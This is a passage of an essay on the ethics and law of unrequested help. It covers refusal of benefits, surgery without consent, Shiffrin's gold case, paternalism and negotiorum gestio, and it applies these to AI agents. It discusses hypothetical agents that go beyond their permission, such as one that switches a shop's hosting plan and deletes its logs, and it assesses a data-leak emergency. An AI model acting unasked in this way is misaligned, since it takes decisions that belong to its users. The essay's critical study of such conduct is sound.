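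The legislature might also require people to stay at home for five days after the system warns them that they are infectious. Fair play gives some support to this rule, but the main reason for it is the danger to other people. Song says this is also the real objection to refusing masks and vaccines. Someone who goes to work with a deadly infection does wrong even if they never wanted the warning system and gain nothing from it.

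Simmons would say that anyone who sincerely thinks the system is a bad bargain has no duty to pay for it. Klosko's own alternative test also supports an objection. People need protection from disease, and AI is only one way to provide it. If asked how they would manage without the system, residents could answer that they would rely on doctors' reports and laboratory tests, as they did a few years earlier. If those methods worked nearly as well, the AI would be a discretionary improvement to an essential service. Its supporters would then have to show how many more infections it catches, or fall back on the argument about packages.

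That answer would fail if the government closed the laboratories after installing the system. Residents would then need the AI, but only because the government had removed the alternative. It would be odd if a supplier could make people owe it support by making itself unavoidable. A better test would compare the new system with what people could have had otherwise, including the service it replaced.

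Private control would weaken the case further. Klosko argues that people should follow a scheme's rules, even rules they think are mistaken, because everyone had an equal say in making them. Customers do not vote on an AI company's terms of service. If a company ran the warning system under contract, it could collect its fee from the government, and the residents would owe any duty of fair play to one another.

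## Whether people may refuse a benefit, and when imposing one wrongs them

Whether someone owes anything for a benefit is a separate question from whether they may refuse it. Falcke owed Emmanuel nothing for the insurance premium, but he got the benefit whether he wanted it or not. Someone with no duty to pay for the outbreak-warning system may still object to having it, and could object just as strongly if it were free.

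The Roman maxim *invito beneficium non datur* ("no benefit is conferred on an unwilling person") supports the objector. It comes from the Digest (50.17.69), a collection of legal writings that Emperor Justinian issued in 533. The compilers took it from a book by the jurist Paulus about assigning freed slaves to a patron's children, so he may have meant something much narrower. Roman lawyers also made exceptions. According to the jurist Gaius, someone who pays another person's debt frees the debtor even if the debtor objects.

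The common law follows the maxim most clearly with gifts. In *Standing v Bowring* (1885), a widow put £6,000 of government stock into the joint names of herself and her godson without telling him. When she later wanted it back, the English Court of Appeal held that he had become a joint owner at once, though he could have refused the stock on learning of it. Chief Justice Abbott had explained the right to refuse in *Townson v Tickell* (1819), reasoning that a gift normally benefits the recipient, but that the recipient is the best judge of whether it does.

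Lawyers call this kind of refusal a disclaimer, and they generally treat the gift as though the recipient had never received it. Under American tax law, the recipient usually has nine months to refuse in writing and must not have accepted any of the gift's benefits in the meantime.

A disclaimer is useful only if the recipient can give the benefit up. The shop owner can go back to the old hosting plan, but Rob Pike could not unread the thank-you email he received. A disclaimer also comes after the gift and implies no criticism of the giver. The widow did nothing wrong by making her gift. With some other benefits, the giver does wrong simply by going ahead without permission.

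### Operations without consent

In *Mohr v Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon, Cornelius Williams, examined her left ear, decided it was in worse condition, and operated on that one instead. Mohr said he had damaged her hearing. The Minnesota Supreme Court described the operation as skilful and successful, but held that it was still a battery, an unlawful touching, if she had not consented. The left ear did not need emergency treatment, so Williams could have waited until she woke up and asked her.

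Mary Schloendorff, a patient at New York Hospital, agreed to an examination under ether. She testified that she had told the staff she did not want an operation, but a surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. In *Schloendorff v Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". An operation without consent therefore wrongs the patient, except in an emergency. Schloendorff still lost her case because, under the law at the time, the charity that ran the hospital was not liable for its surgeons' actions.

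Williams behaved much like a coding agent that is told to fix one bug, finds a worse one and repairs that instead. The parallel is limited because courts protect bodies far more strictly than files, and a user can often undo a repair. But both Williams and the agent treat permission for one job as permission for another that seems more useful.

### Gold from the sky

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, argued in 1999 that a benefit may not justify the harm that comes with it, even when the benefit is larger. She was writing about whether parents can harm children by creating them, but her best-known example, which Singh retells in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, concerns a gift. A rich man called Wealthy flies over an island whose people don't need money and drops a hundred cubes of gold, taking care not to hit anyone. He has no other way to deliver them.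 Most of the islanders are surprised and happy, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. He is still better off overall because he keeps the gold.

Shiffrin thinks that Unlucky may still demand compensation for his broken arm. She contrasts Wealthy with a rescuer who has to break a drowning person's arm to pull them out of the water. The rescuer owes nothing because he had to break the arm to prevent a greater harm, whereas Wealthy only made comfortable people richer.

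She calls such gains "pure benefits", meaning improvements other than the removal or prevention of a harm. Her examples include an exceptional memory and 20 extra IQ points. A surgeon may break an unconscious patient's arm to save her life, but not to make her cleverer. Singh turns this into a principle. Someone may knowingly impose a serious harm on a person who has not consented only if they reasonably expect to save that person from another harm, and the harm imposed is the smaller of the two.

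Under the principle, actions that look alike can be judged differently. An AI agent that takes a shop's website offline for an hour to stop a thief copying customers' card numbers is like the rescuer, but if it causes the same outage to raise sales, it is like Wealthy.

The example may be persuasive partly because Wealthy's act is dangerous. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2012 lecture notes, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, point out that he could have killed someone, which would be a reason to condemn him even if every cube had missed. Fewer people would blame him if he had dropped bundles of banknotes that could at most bruise someone.

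The lecture notes also offer a simpler explanation of why harms seem to matter more than benefits. Perhaps both can be measured on one scale, but losses count for more than equal gains. If a loss counts double, only a benefit of more than 20 outweighs a harm of 10. On this view enough gold would justify the broken arm, whereas under Singh's principle no amount would.

In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) describes a weaker version of her earlier view, on which a person may sometimes harm another to benefit them but needs a stronger justification than a rescuer does. The benefit might have to be especially large, or the benefactor might need a good motive and have to accept liability for any harm. She still thinks a patient who is glad of a benefit could claim compensation for a harm that came with it. Singh doubts a promise of compensation can make the original act permissible.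 If he is right, offering refunds would not make it permissible for an AI company to experiment on its customers.

Philosophers have argued more about Shiffrin's definition of harm. Many hold that an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that view, Wealthy did not harm Unlucky on balance. Shiffrin instead defines harm as a condition so foreign to a person's will that it creates a serious gap or conflict between the two. A broken arm is such a condition, whatever benefits come with it. For the same reason, she thinks amputating a leg to save a life is a harm, though a justified one.

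In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) raises several problems for this definition. People can harm mice, which probably have no will. A masochist's injuries are harms even though he wants them. A child may find her mother's order to get out of the mud deeply contrary to her will, but the order does not harm her. Shiffrin had anticipated cases like the mouse, saying that plants and insects suffer harm only in an extended sense and that she was seeking the notion of harm that matters most in morality. Rabenberg finds this unconvincing, since killing and maiming matter a great deal in morality and can happen to animals too.

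These objections damage the definition more than the principle. Someone could replace the definition with a list of harms, such as pain, injury and death, and still think that Wealthy wronged Unlucky. But Rabenberg and Shiffrin also disagree about a case that is relevant to most disputes about AI agents. Rabenberg thinks a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm, and Shiffrin thinks he suffers none. By her standard, a thriving shop that loses $250 worth of logs may not have been harmed either. If the agent wronged the owner, it is probably because it made a decision that was the owner's to make.

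### Mistakes and settled wishes

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. Whether it is wrong depends partly on whether the person has made a mistake. In John Stuart Mill's 1859 example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism overrides a settled and informed wish, for example by stopping a mountaineer who knows and accepts the risks.

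Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a folder of old stories, wrongly thinking that there are copies elsewhere. An agent that waits and tells the user there are no copies is helping them get what they want. But if the user knows that these are the only copies and wants them gone, an agent that secretly keeps a backup has overridden a settled wish. The user might be grateful ten years later, but the agent would still have made a decision that belonged to the user.

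The usual defence of soft paternalism is that a mistaken choice is not fully the person's own, but Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false beliefs make a decision less autonomous. If Taylor is right, the order to delete the stories was entirely the user's own, and the case for waiting is that the user would lose something they wanted to keep. The agent also has less excuse for force than Mill's official, because it has time to warn the user.

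Anyone who wants to override a settled wish can try to describe it as a mistake. An AI company might say that a shop owner who prefers a slow, cheap website does not understand how many customers leave before a page loads. The owner may understand this but not want a bigger business. A fair test is to tell the owner the facts. If they still want the slow website, they were not making that mistake.

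### Agreement that nobody gave

People who intervene often say that the recipient would have agreed. This appeal to hypothetical consent is natural when a patient is unconscious, but it does not always justify imposing something on someone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday would not make it fair to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

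Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why the defence that someone would have agreed works in some cases and fails in others. He distinguishes two things people value about autonomy, which are sovereignty (having the final say) and nonalienation (living in a way that fits one's own deep commitments). What a person would have agreed to can matter a great deal for nonalienation. For example, a doctor with an unconscious Jehovah's Witness should ask whether this patient would accept a blood transfusion, not whether most patients would. But hypothetical consent cannot give someone sovereignty, because they have not expressed a decision.

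If the shop owner would have agreed to the faster hosting plan, the move probably fits their commitments, but it still took away their choice. That loss is fairly minor for a hosting plan but serious for surgery because, as Enoch argues in later work, people live more autonomously the more control they have over their own lives.

Hypothetical consent might explain the gold case without Shiffrin's principle, since a drowning person would almost certainly agree to a broken arm and Unlucky might not have agreed to one. According to the MIT notes, Shiffrin replies that rescue and enrichment would still differ even if both people were equally likely to agree. She adds that consent to benefits may be harder to guess, because their value is more personal. Singh accepts the first reply, but it mostly restates the disputed intuition. The second is more convincing, and it applies well to AI agents.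 Nearly every shop owner wants to protect customers' card numbers from thieves, but owners differ a lot in how much they want their businesses to grow.

### Better off by their own lights

Someone could find all of this too fussy. If an intervention leaves everybody better off by their own lights, nobody seems to have grounds for complaint. Hanna, in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, defends the account of harm that best fits this thought. An event *e* is harmful overall for a person if and only if

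*W*(without *e*) > *W*(with *e*),

where *W* is how well things go for that person. Wealthy's flight passes this test for Unlucky, whose life went better because of it. To reach the conclusion that Wealthy did no wrong, one must add that an act can wrong people only by making them worse off. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses this kind of reasoning and finds that it excuses a disturbingly large share of choices about the future.

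Ordinary trespass also counts against the added premise. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into an empty house, naps in the owner's bed and leaves everything as he found it. The owner is no worse off, but most people would say that the stranger wronged the owner by using the house without permission. If he left $50 on the pillow, the owner would be better off, but the stranger would still have had no right to use the house.

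A defender of this view could answer that people who dislike intruders are worse off by their own standards when one comes in. People also want to be asked. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, argues that the opportunity to choose can itself be valuable to patients, apart from the act of choosing. But once such wishes count, the view forbids most of what Shiffrin would forbid and excuses only interventions that people would not mind having no say in.

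Even in that form, the view helps an AI company very little. Suppose the company's agents make unrequested changes for 1,000 shops, and 950 gain while 50 lose. The average result may be excellent, but under this view an intervention is excusable only if it leaves everyone better off, and the company cannot know in advance which shops will lose.

### Help that changes what people want

Judging an intervention by people's own standards is also unreliable if the intervention changes what they want. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI could change what its users want even while doing exactly what they intend. They think a safe system must also preserve agency, by which they mean a person's future ability to choose among several worthwhile goals and achieve them.

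They measure agency by adding up the value of a person's available goals:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ)

Here *f* is the value of a goal, based on how much it would contribute to the person's long-term well-being and how able they are to achieve it. A big gain on one goal could hide a loss on another in a simple total, so when an action lowers a goal's value, the new value is multiplied by a penalty weight, ζ. Suppose a person has two goals worth 10 each, and an AI's advice would raise one to 16 and lower the other to 5. The simple total rises from 20 to 21. If ζ is 0.2, the second goal counts for only 1, the total falls to 17, and the AI should not give the advice.

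If a goal that has disappeared counts as zero, the formula's penalty has no effect when an action removes an option completely, because any weight times zero is still zero. Mitelut and colleagues worry most about this case. Subtracting a penalty for the size of the drop would fix the problem.

Simulations by Mitelut and colleagues show how options might disappear. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run, while random outside influences change how much the person values each one. The choices stay fairly evenly spread. The researchers then add an honest AI adviser that recommends whatever it expects the person to value most, and slightly raises how much the person values that option. Each nudge is only one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing one option almost every time. An adviser that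 never updates its first estimate of the person's values narrows the choices less, but still narrows them. A firm limit on how far the adviser can shift an option's value largely prevents the narrowing.

The result is not very surprising, because random influences tend to cancel out while the adviser's nudges reinforce each other. It does not show that real assistants have this effect. More interestingly, the person collects much more reward with the adviser than without it. They are better off by their own standards, but the adviser helped to set those standards. Someone who judged the advice only by the person's satisfaction at the end would approve of it.

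Protecting agency can become paternalistic. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge which actions preserve human agency, because people are bad at noticing when they lose control. But a widower may want an AI to plan all his meals so that he can stop thinking about food. If the AI refused in order to keep his options open, it would be overriding a settled wish.

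### Asking for a human doctor

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients should have a right to refuse the use of AI in diagnosing them and planning their treatment. Doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, and patients may fear that AI will weaken this relationship. AI systems can also be biased and hard to explain. Ploug and Holm also think that patients may reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care and society.

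In a reply the same year, Iñigo de Miguel Beriain accepted the right but not all of Ploug and Holm's reasons for it. He objected that if the right depended on whether a patient's concerns were rational, somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. He would base it instead on autonomy and respect for a plural society. He would also limit it when a refusal would oblige doctors to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, cost too much, or deprive other patients of adequate care. Ploug and Holm have since argued for a right to a second opinion on an AI's diagnosis, which lets a patient have the AI's help without depending on it alone.

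The surgery cases support only part of what such a patient wants. Cardozo's principle lets her refuse a scan, even if the AI that reads the scans finds more cancers than any radiologist. It does not oblige the hospital to provide a radiologist instead. That is a claim on other people's time, and the amount of time depends on how many patients ask. If a human reading takes ten minutes and 20 patients in 1,000 ask for one, the hospital needs a little over three hours of a radiologist's time. If 500 ask, it needs 83 hours.

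Refusal means little without an alternative. A patient who must choose between an AI diagnosis and no diagnosis is in much the same position as a Microsoft subscriber who believes they can avoid Copilot only by cancelling. The case for keeping some human doctors available is particularly strong while a hospital is replacing them, because the hospital is taking away a choice its patients already had.

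### Handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. According to Mills, they think that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show these are safer, people should drive much less.

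Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

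Rival executives objected to the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had made a related argument in a Harvard lecture, later adapted as his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the industry has largely accepted that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies because people think this is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good.

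Amodei replied the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

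The two sides' stated positions are fairly close. Altman and Amodei both say that people should stay in control, and both run companies that automate more work every year. The reasoning that Mills attributes to some Anthropic employees is more radical, and the surgery cases show what is wrong with it. A competent adult may refuse an operation even if it would certainly save their life. Proof that AI decides better would give people a strong reason to accept its decisions, but it would not entitle anyone to impose them.

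Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, though many tasks fall in between. Designing a drug leaves each patient free to decline it. An AI system that decides who gets a scarce drug is also completing a task, but the patients it ranks last cannot opt out. The car example has a similar problem. A person who prefers to drive risks other people's lives as well as their own, so a city could restrict human driving to prevent harm to others, without appealing to the driver's own good. That argument would not justify letting AI choose where people go.

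### Benefits that nobody can refuse alone

One person's refusal can stop a public good only by depriving everyone else of it. In *Ryan v Attorney General* (1965), Gladys Ryan challenged Ireland's plan to add fluoride to the public water supply, which her neighbours also drank. The Irish courts recognised that she had a right to bodily integrity, but held that the plan did not violate it, since she had not shown that the fluoride was dangerous.

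Refusal must therefore mean something weaker for such benefits. Objectors can ask for an alternative that avoids the benefit, such as a tap of untreated water or a paper form at an office that has moved to AI. They may be able to refuse to contribute, which Klosko allows if their objection is sincere and reasonable. They can also refuse the separate burdens that come with a benefit. For example, a resident who cannot stop an outbreak-warning system from making the town safer can still object to its reading her medical records.

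As for the benefit itself, objectors are left with a say in the collective decision. A vote does not give each of them what they want, and a majority can still seriously harm a few people merely to make the rest richer, as Wealthy did. But holding a vote at least treats objectors as people with a claim to be heard, and Wealthy never treated the islanders that way.

A collective refusal also has to remain possible after the first vote. Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid, and ten years later a majority wants human engineers back. If nobody has trained engineers in the meantime, voters may still have the legal right to take the grid back, but nobody will know how to run it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a similar fear that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand the finance, politics and science they depend on.

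## What the law requires of people who help without being asked

Common-law courts mostly deal with people who help without being asked by refusing to make anyone pay them. Legal systems that descend from Roman law also impose duties on these helpers through *negotiorum gestio*, Latin for "management of affairs", which treats someone who looks after another person's affairs without authority almost as if the two had a contract.

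Suppose a storm tears a hole in the roof of a house while the owner is trekking out of phone range, and a neighbour hires a roofer. The neighbour qualifies as an intervener because he knows the house isn't his, and no contract or official duty requires him to act. He must then do the job as the owner would want, take reasonable care, tell the owner as soon as he can, and not abandon the work halfway. Afterwards he has to account for what he did and hand over anything he got from it. If he sold some old copper from the roof for €150, that money belongs to the owner. If he paid the roofer €800, he can usually claim it back from the owner, though often he can claim nothing for his own time.

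### From friends to rescuers

Negotiorum gestio began with favours between friends. According to Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, Romans had social duties to look after the affairs of people close to them, or of their clients. Nobody could sue to enforce such a duty, but a person who acted on one could acquire a legal claim or face one. The usual cases concerned property and money, such as repairing a dilapidated house or going to court for someone else. Roman lawyers did not apply negotiorum gestio to people who were hurt while rescuing others.

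Later European lawyers applied the Roman rules on unrequested help more widely, partly because Roman law had no general claim for unjust enrichment. Some applied them even when the recipient had protested. In the eighteenth century, writers on natural law began to explain the rules as a fictitious contract, in which the intervener meant to act for the recipient, who would presumably have agreed. Modern economists similarly argue that the law supplies the contract the parties would have made if bargaining had not been too costly.

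This explanation narrowed the institution. People can be presumed to want someone to save their house from collapse, but Jansen thinks nobody has to tolerate interference that is merely useful. From the nineteenth century on, the standard example was altruistic help in an emergency.

An AI agent with access to someone's accounts is more like the Roman friend managing an estate than like a passer-by at a fire. But most of its unrequested work is merely useful, and the modern approach gives little support to such work.

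### Who has the easier claim

*The Place of Negotiorum Gestio in English Law* (Marasinghe, 1976) quotes a standard description of Roman law in which the recipient had the primary action against the intervener, who had only a counter-action for reimbursement. Jansen finds that most European systems have kept this asymmetry. A recipient can demand an account, any profits and compensation for mismanagement even if the intervener had no good reason to step in, but the intervener can recover expenses only if the intervention was justified.

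If a man sells his absent neighbour's firewood for €300 and spends €40 delivering it, he must hand over the €300 whether he meant to help or to keep the money. He can claim back the €40 only if selling the wood was the right thing to do. Jansen explains that a recipient needs even more protection from someone who intervenes selfishly than from a well-meaning friend.

In the twentieth century, many German and French writers wanted both sides' claims to depend on whether the intervention was justified. This approach was tidier, but Jansen says no legal system accepted it, because it left recipients unprotected against people who had no right to interfere.

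Some of these writers also thought that an intervener who reasonably misjudged the recipient's interests should be paid. Jansen says the law has never accepted this either. A reasonable mistake may excuse the intervener from blame, but it does not create a right to payment. This is a further problem for an AI company that wants to charge for extra work its agent did after honestly mistaking a question for an instruction.

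### Germany, France and Scotland

Sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code cover people who intervene uninvited. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation, an intervener must act as the recipient's interests require, taking account of the recipient's real or presumed wishes. The intervener must also notify the recipient as soon as appropriate and, unless delay is dangerous, wait for a decision. If a neighbour can reach the owner of a leaking house by phone and a tarpaulin will keep the rain out, he should put up the tarpaulin and call before hiring a roofer.

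Under German law, people who should have known that their help was unwelcome must pay for any damage that results, even if they did the work carefully. If the owner had said to leave the roof alone because he was about to demolish the house, the neighbour would have to pay for a skylight that the roofer cracked despite working carefully. But someone trying to avert imminent danger is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence. The recipient's objection does not count in a few cases, such as when the helper performs a duty of the recipient's that the public interest requires to be met in time.

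Similar rules apply to people who already have instructions. Section 665, as translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another* (2021), lets them depart from an instruction if they can assume the client would approve. They must tell the client first and wait for an answer unless delay would be dangerous. The rule also covers paid contracts to manage someone's affairs, so it may be the closest match for an AI agent that works for its own user.

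France rewrote its rules in 2016. In the French Ministry of Justice's translation, a person who "knowingly and usefully" manages another's affairs has all the duties of an authorised agent and must carry on until the recipient can take over. The new text covers only useful management, although Jansen had thought, when the reform was in draft, that it would extend the rules to unjustified interventions. Interveners may also act partly in their own interest, in which case the two sides share the cost in proportion to their interests. If a shopkeeper spends €900 repairing a burst pipe and the upstairs neighbour has two-thirds of the interest in the repair, the neighbour owes €600.

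Scots law is closer to the Roman original. In *Preserving Life and Limb*, Brown (2022) imagines someone who takes a very drunk friend home by taxi, finds the keys in the friend's pocket and puts the friend to bed. The helper can claim the fare. The doctrine should also protect the helper from being sued for handling the friend and entering the house, if the friend would presumably have agreed to both. Brown's *Medical Intervention and Incapax Patients* compares the claim to a sword and the protection to a shield. A helper who knows that the recipient would object has neither the claim nor the protection, and may be liable as an officious intermeddler. Scottish courts have so far applied the doctrine only to money and property, though Brown argues that it should cover health and safety too.

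Rearranging someone else's finances is particularly risky. In *James Graham v Elizabeth Ker* (1758), a Scottish appeal to the House of Lords, a man without legal authority moved a loan to a new borrower on behalf of someone too weak-minded to manage money. When the new borrower failed, he was liable for moving the loan, even though the person he was helping had been present and agreed.

The three systems also differ in what a justified intervener can claim.

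| | Expenses | Pay for the work | The intervener's own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | Sometimes, for professionals | Yes, including injuries in a rescue |
| France | Yes, with interest | Generally no | Yes |
| Scotland | Yes | No | No |

In the twentieth century, German and French courts became more generous to professionals who helped without being asked, then grew more cautious. Jansen attributes this caution mainly to claims for unwanted medical services and claims by people who traced heirs unasked and then wanted a fee. Companies whose AI agents find things to fix would be making the same sort of claim if they asked to be paid for the work.

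### Emergencies in the common law

English law has no general institution of this kind, but Sheehan (2006), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, argues that it has an equivalent. English courts often call people who intervene officious and refuse to help them, but Sheehan thinks this gives a misleading impression of the law. On Sheehan's account, people who intervene can sometimes recover their expenses and losses, and have a defence to intentional wrongs such as trespass, but they remain liable for negligence.

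Some old cases allowed people who helped without being asked to recover their costs. In *Jenkins v Tucker* (1788), a father recovered the cost of burying his married daughter from her husband, who was in Jamaica when she died. In *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), a railway company recovered the cost of stabling a horse that nobody had collected.

English lawyers usually discuss such cases under headings like "agency of necessity", which Marasinghe considers the closest relative of the Roman institution. Agency of necessity does not depend on the recipient's consent, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it arises only in narrow circumstances. Jansen also describes the common-law remedies as highly specific. He and Sheehan disagree more about whether a collection of exceptions amounts to a single concept than about what courts do. A recipient in England may be worse off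 than one in Germany, because no general rule in England requires every intervener to report and wait.

American courts developed an exception for medical emergencies. In *Cotnam v Wisdom* (1907), an Arkansas case, two doctors operated on a man named Harrison after a streetcar accident left him unconscious. He died without waking, and his estate refused to pay. The state's supreme court held that the doctors could recover a reasonable fee, even though Harrison had been unable to agree to one and the operation had failed. But it ordered a new trial because the jury should not have considered how rich he was.

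*Nursing Care Services v Dobos* (1980) went further, because the patient was alert for part of her treatment. According to PastPaperHero's *Nursing Care Services, Inc. v. Dobos*, Mary Dobos was in a Florida hospital with an abdominal aneurysm when her doctor ordered round-the-clock nursing. She received two weeks of care in hospital, 48 hours just after she left, and two more weeks at home. The bill was $3,723.90. She accepted that she or her daughter had authorised the 48 hours, but said she had never agreed to pay for the rest and had thought Medicare might cover it.

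The appeals court made the patient pay for both the hospital care and the home nursing. The hospital care fell under the emergency exception. At home she could have dismissed the nurses but did not, so the court treated her as having accepted their services. The home nursing is less convincing as a case of free acceptance, because a patient who thinks a public insurer may be paying has much less reason to send the nurses away.

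Under section 21 of the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution*, a person who saves someone else's property or economic interests may also recover payment if the circumstances justified acting without a request and it was reasonable to assume the owner would want the help. The amount is the loss avoided or a reasonable charge, whichever is lower, so someone who prevents a $50,000 loss with $100 of work can recover only $100.

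### The European model rules

Legal scholars in the Study Group on a European Civil Code and the Acquis Group wrote the Draft Common Frame of Reference (*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*, 2009), a set of rules that is not law anywhere. Book V covers "benevolent intervention in another's affairs". It applies to people who act mainly to benefit someone else, if they have a reasonable ground for acting or the recipient promptly approves of what they did.

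Under Book V, an intervener has no reasonable ground if they

- had a reasonable opportunity to discover the recipient's wishes and did not take it, or
- knew, or should have known, that the recipient did not want the help.

A neighbour who could easily have phoned the owner before bringing in a roofer, but didn't, has no reasonable ground for acting, even if the roofer did the job well.

While helping, the intervener must take reasonable care, follow the recipient's likely wishes and, as far as possible, keep the recipient informed and seek consent before doing more. The intervener may not stop without good reason. Afterwards they must report and account to the recipient without undue delay, and hand over whatever they obtained. They can claim reasonable expenses and, if they were acting in the course of their trade, the usual rate of pay. They can claim less if they meant the help as a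 gift or if the recipient would otherwise owe an excessive amount.

Jansen criticised the 2006 version of these rules. He thought they were modelled on the justified rescuer, and were neither a fair picture of European law nor a convincing proposal for changing it. His objection also applies to the 2009 text, because the duties to report and hand over are part of Book V, which covers only interveners who had a reasonable ground or later won the recipient's approval. The neighbour who didn't bother to phone isn't covered, so the owner would have to rely on the separate rules about damage and unjust enrichment. Under the older approach, that neighbour would owe a full account.

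Sprau (2006), in *Benevolent intervention in another's affairs*, was kinder, calling the draft "a balanced instrument". But he wanted more discussion of its scope, the duty to continue, and the intervener's power to act in the recipient's name.

### A test for AI agents

Nobody wrote these rules for software, so any test for AI agents is an inference from them. A sensible one would combine Book V's account of when to intervene with the older principle that every intervener owes duties. An unrequested action would pass if the answer to all these questions was yes:

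1. Was it impossible to get an answer from the recipient in time?
2. Would waiting have caused harm, rather than just delaying an improvement?
3. Did what the agent knew suggest that the recipient would want the action?
4. Did the agent act carefully, and do no more than was needed until the recipient could decide?
5. Did it report promptly, account for what it spent and hand over what it obtained?

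An agent that should never have intervened would still have to act carefully, report what it did and hand over anything it obtained. Otherwise the least justified interventions would carry the fewest duties, which is Jansen's criticism of the modern approach.

The test does not require an intention to help, as Book V does. It is unclear whether software has intentions, and the company behind it wants to be paid. Leaving out motive simplifies the test without disadvantaging the recipient.

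Because an AI system cannot owe anything, the duties would fall on the company, which would have to build an agent that asks, keeps records and reports. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists' thinking about agents has gaps on disclosure and loyalty. Under the duty to hand over, an agent that opens an account for someone should give them the password and the receipt, and pass on any refund. The duty to continue matters because an agent that uses up its allowance halfway through moving a database may leave its user worse off than if it had never started.

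The agent that moved the shop's website fails the first question because it was talking with the owner at the time and could easily have asked.

Nothing bad would have happened if the owner had been at lunch. The slow site was costing about $400 a month in sales, or roughly 55 cents an hour, so waiting from Friday evening to Monday morning would have cost about $33.

The owner might well have wanted the faster plan, but probably didn't want to lose the old logs. If German law applied, the company would probably have to pay for the logs however carefully the agent deleted them, because it should have realised that the owner would object. The agent also owes the owner the login details for the new plan and an account of the new $90 charge, the deleted files and the extra work on the bill.

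Most friendly gestures towards strangers also fail. The AI Village agents could hardly have asked Rob Pike whether he wanted an email without sending him one. But not sending a thank-you note would have harmed nobody, so they did not need to take the risk.

### A leak in the middle of the night

Sometimes the recipient is out of reach. In a hypothetical case, a woman who runs a booking service for dental clinics asks an agent at 11 p.m. to prepare a report from her files, then goes to bed. At 2 a.m. the agent finds that a folder of 9,000 patient records is open to the internet and that an unknown computer is copying 100 of them a minute. It will have them all by 3:30, but she won't get up until 7.

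The agent rings her phone and messages her business partner. After ten minutes without an answer, it makes the folder private. This also takes her booking page offline, which costs her $200 in bookings by morning. She wakes up to a message from the agent explaining what it saw, which setting it changed, how to change it back and why the page is down.

The agent's action passes the test because nobody answered, the harm was under way, and almost any owner would want to stop it. The agent also changed one setting, which the owner can change back. Another 1,000 records were copied during the ten minutes the agent spent ringing, so if the copying had been much faster, the agent should have closed the folder first and rung afterwards.

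The excuse that the user could not be reached would be much weaker if the company had given its agent no way to wake anyone. If the user would have answered a phone call, they were unreachable only because of how the company designed its product, and the company should not benefit from that.

Closing the folder also ends the emergency. If the agent went on to delete the records, email 9,000 patients or break into the unknown computer, it would fail the test, because those decisions could wait until 7.

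The owner should probably bear the $200 loss, since the agent acted carefully. It is harder to decide who should pay if the agent carelessly locks every clinic out of its files. Under the German rule for imminent danger, an intervener is liable only for gross negligence or intentional harm, while in England, according to Sheehan, ordinary negligence is enough for liability. The German rule makes sense for people, who may hesitate to help if one slip could ruin them. The English rule seems better for AI agents, because they tend to do too much rather than too little, and the companies that build them can test them and buy insurance.

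The case becomes much harder if the woman had told the agent not to change anything on the live system that night. Under Book V, an agent that knows its help is unwanted has no reasonable ground to act. But she was probably thinking of a broken booking page, not a leak, so her instruction may not show what she would want now. The German exception for duties in the public interest might override even a clear refusal, because the records belong to patients who have a right to their privacy.

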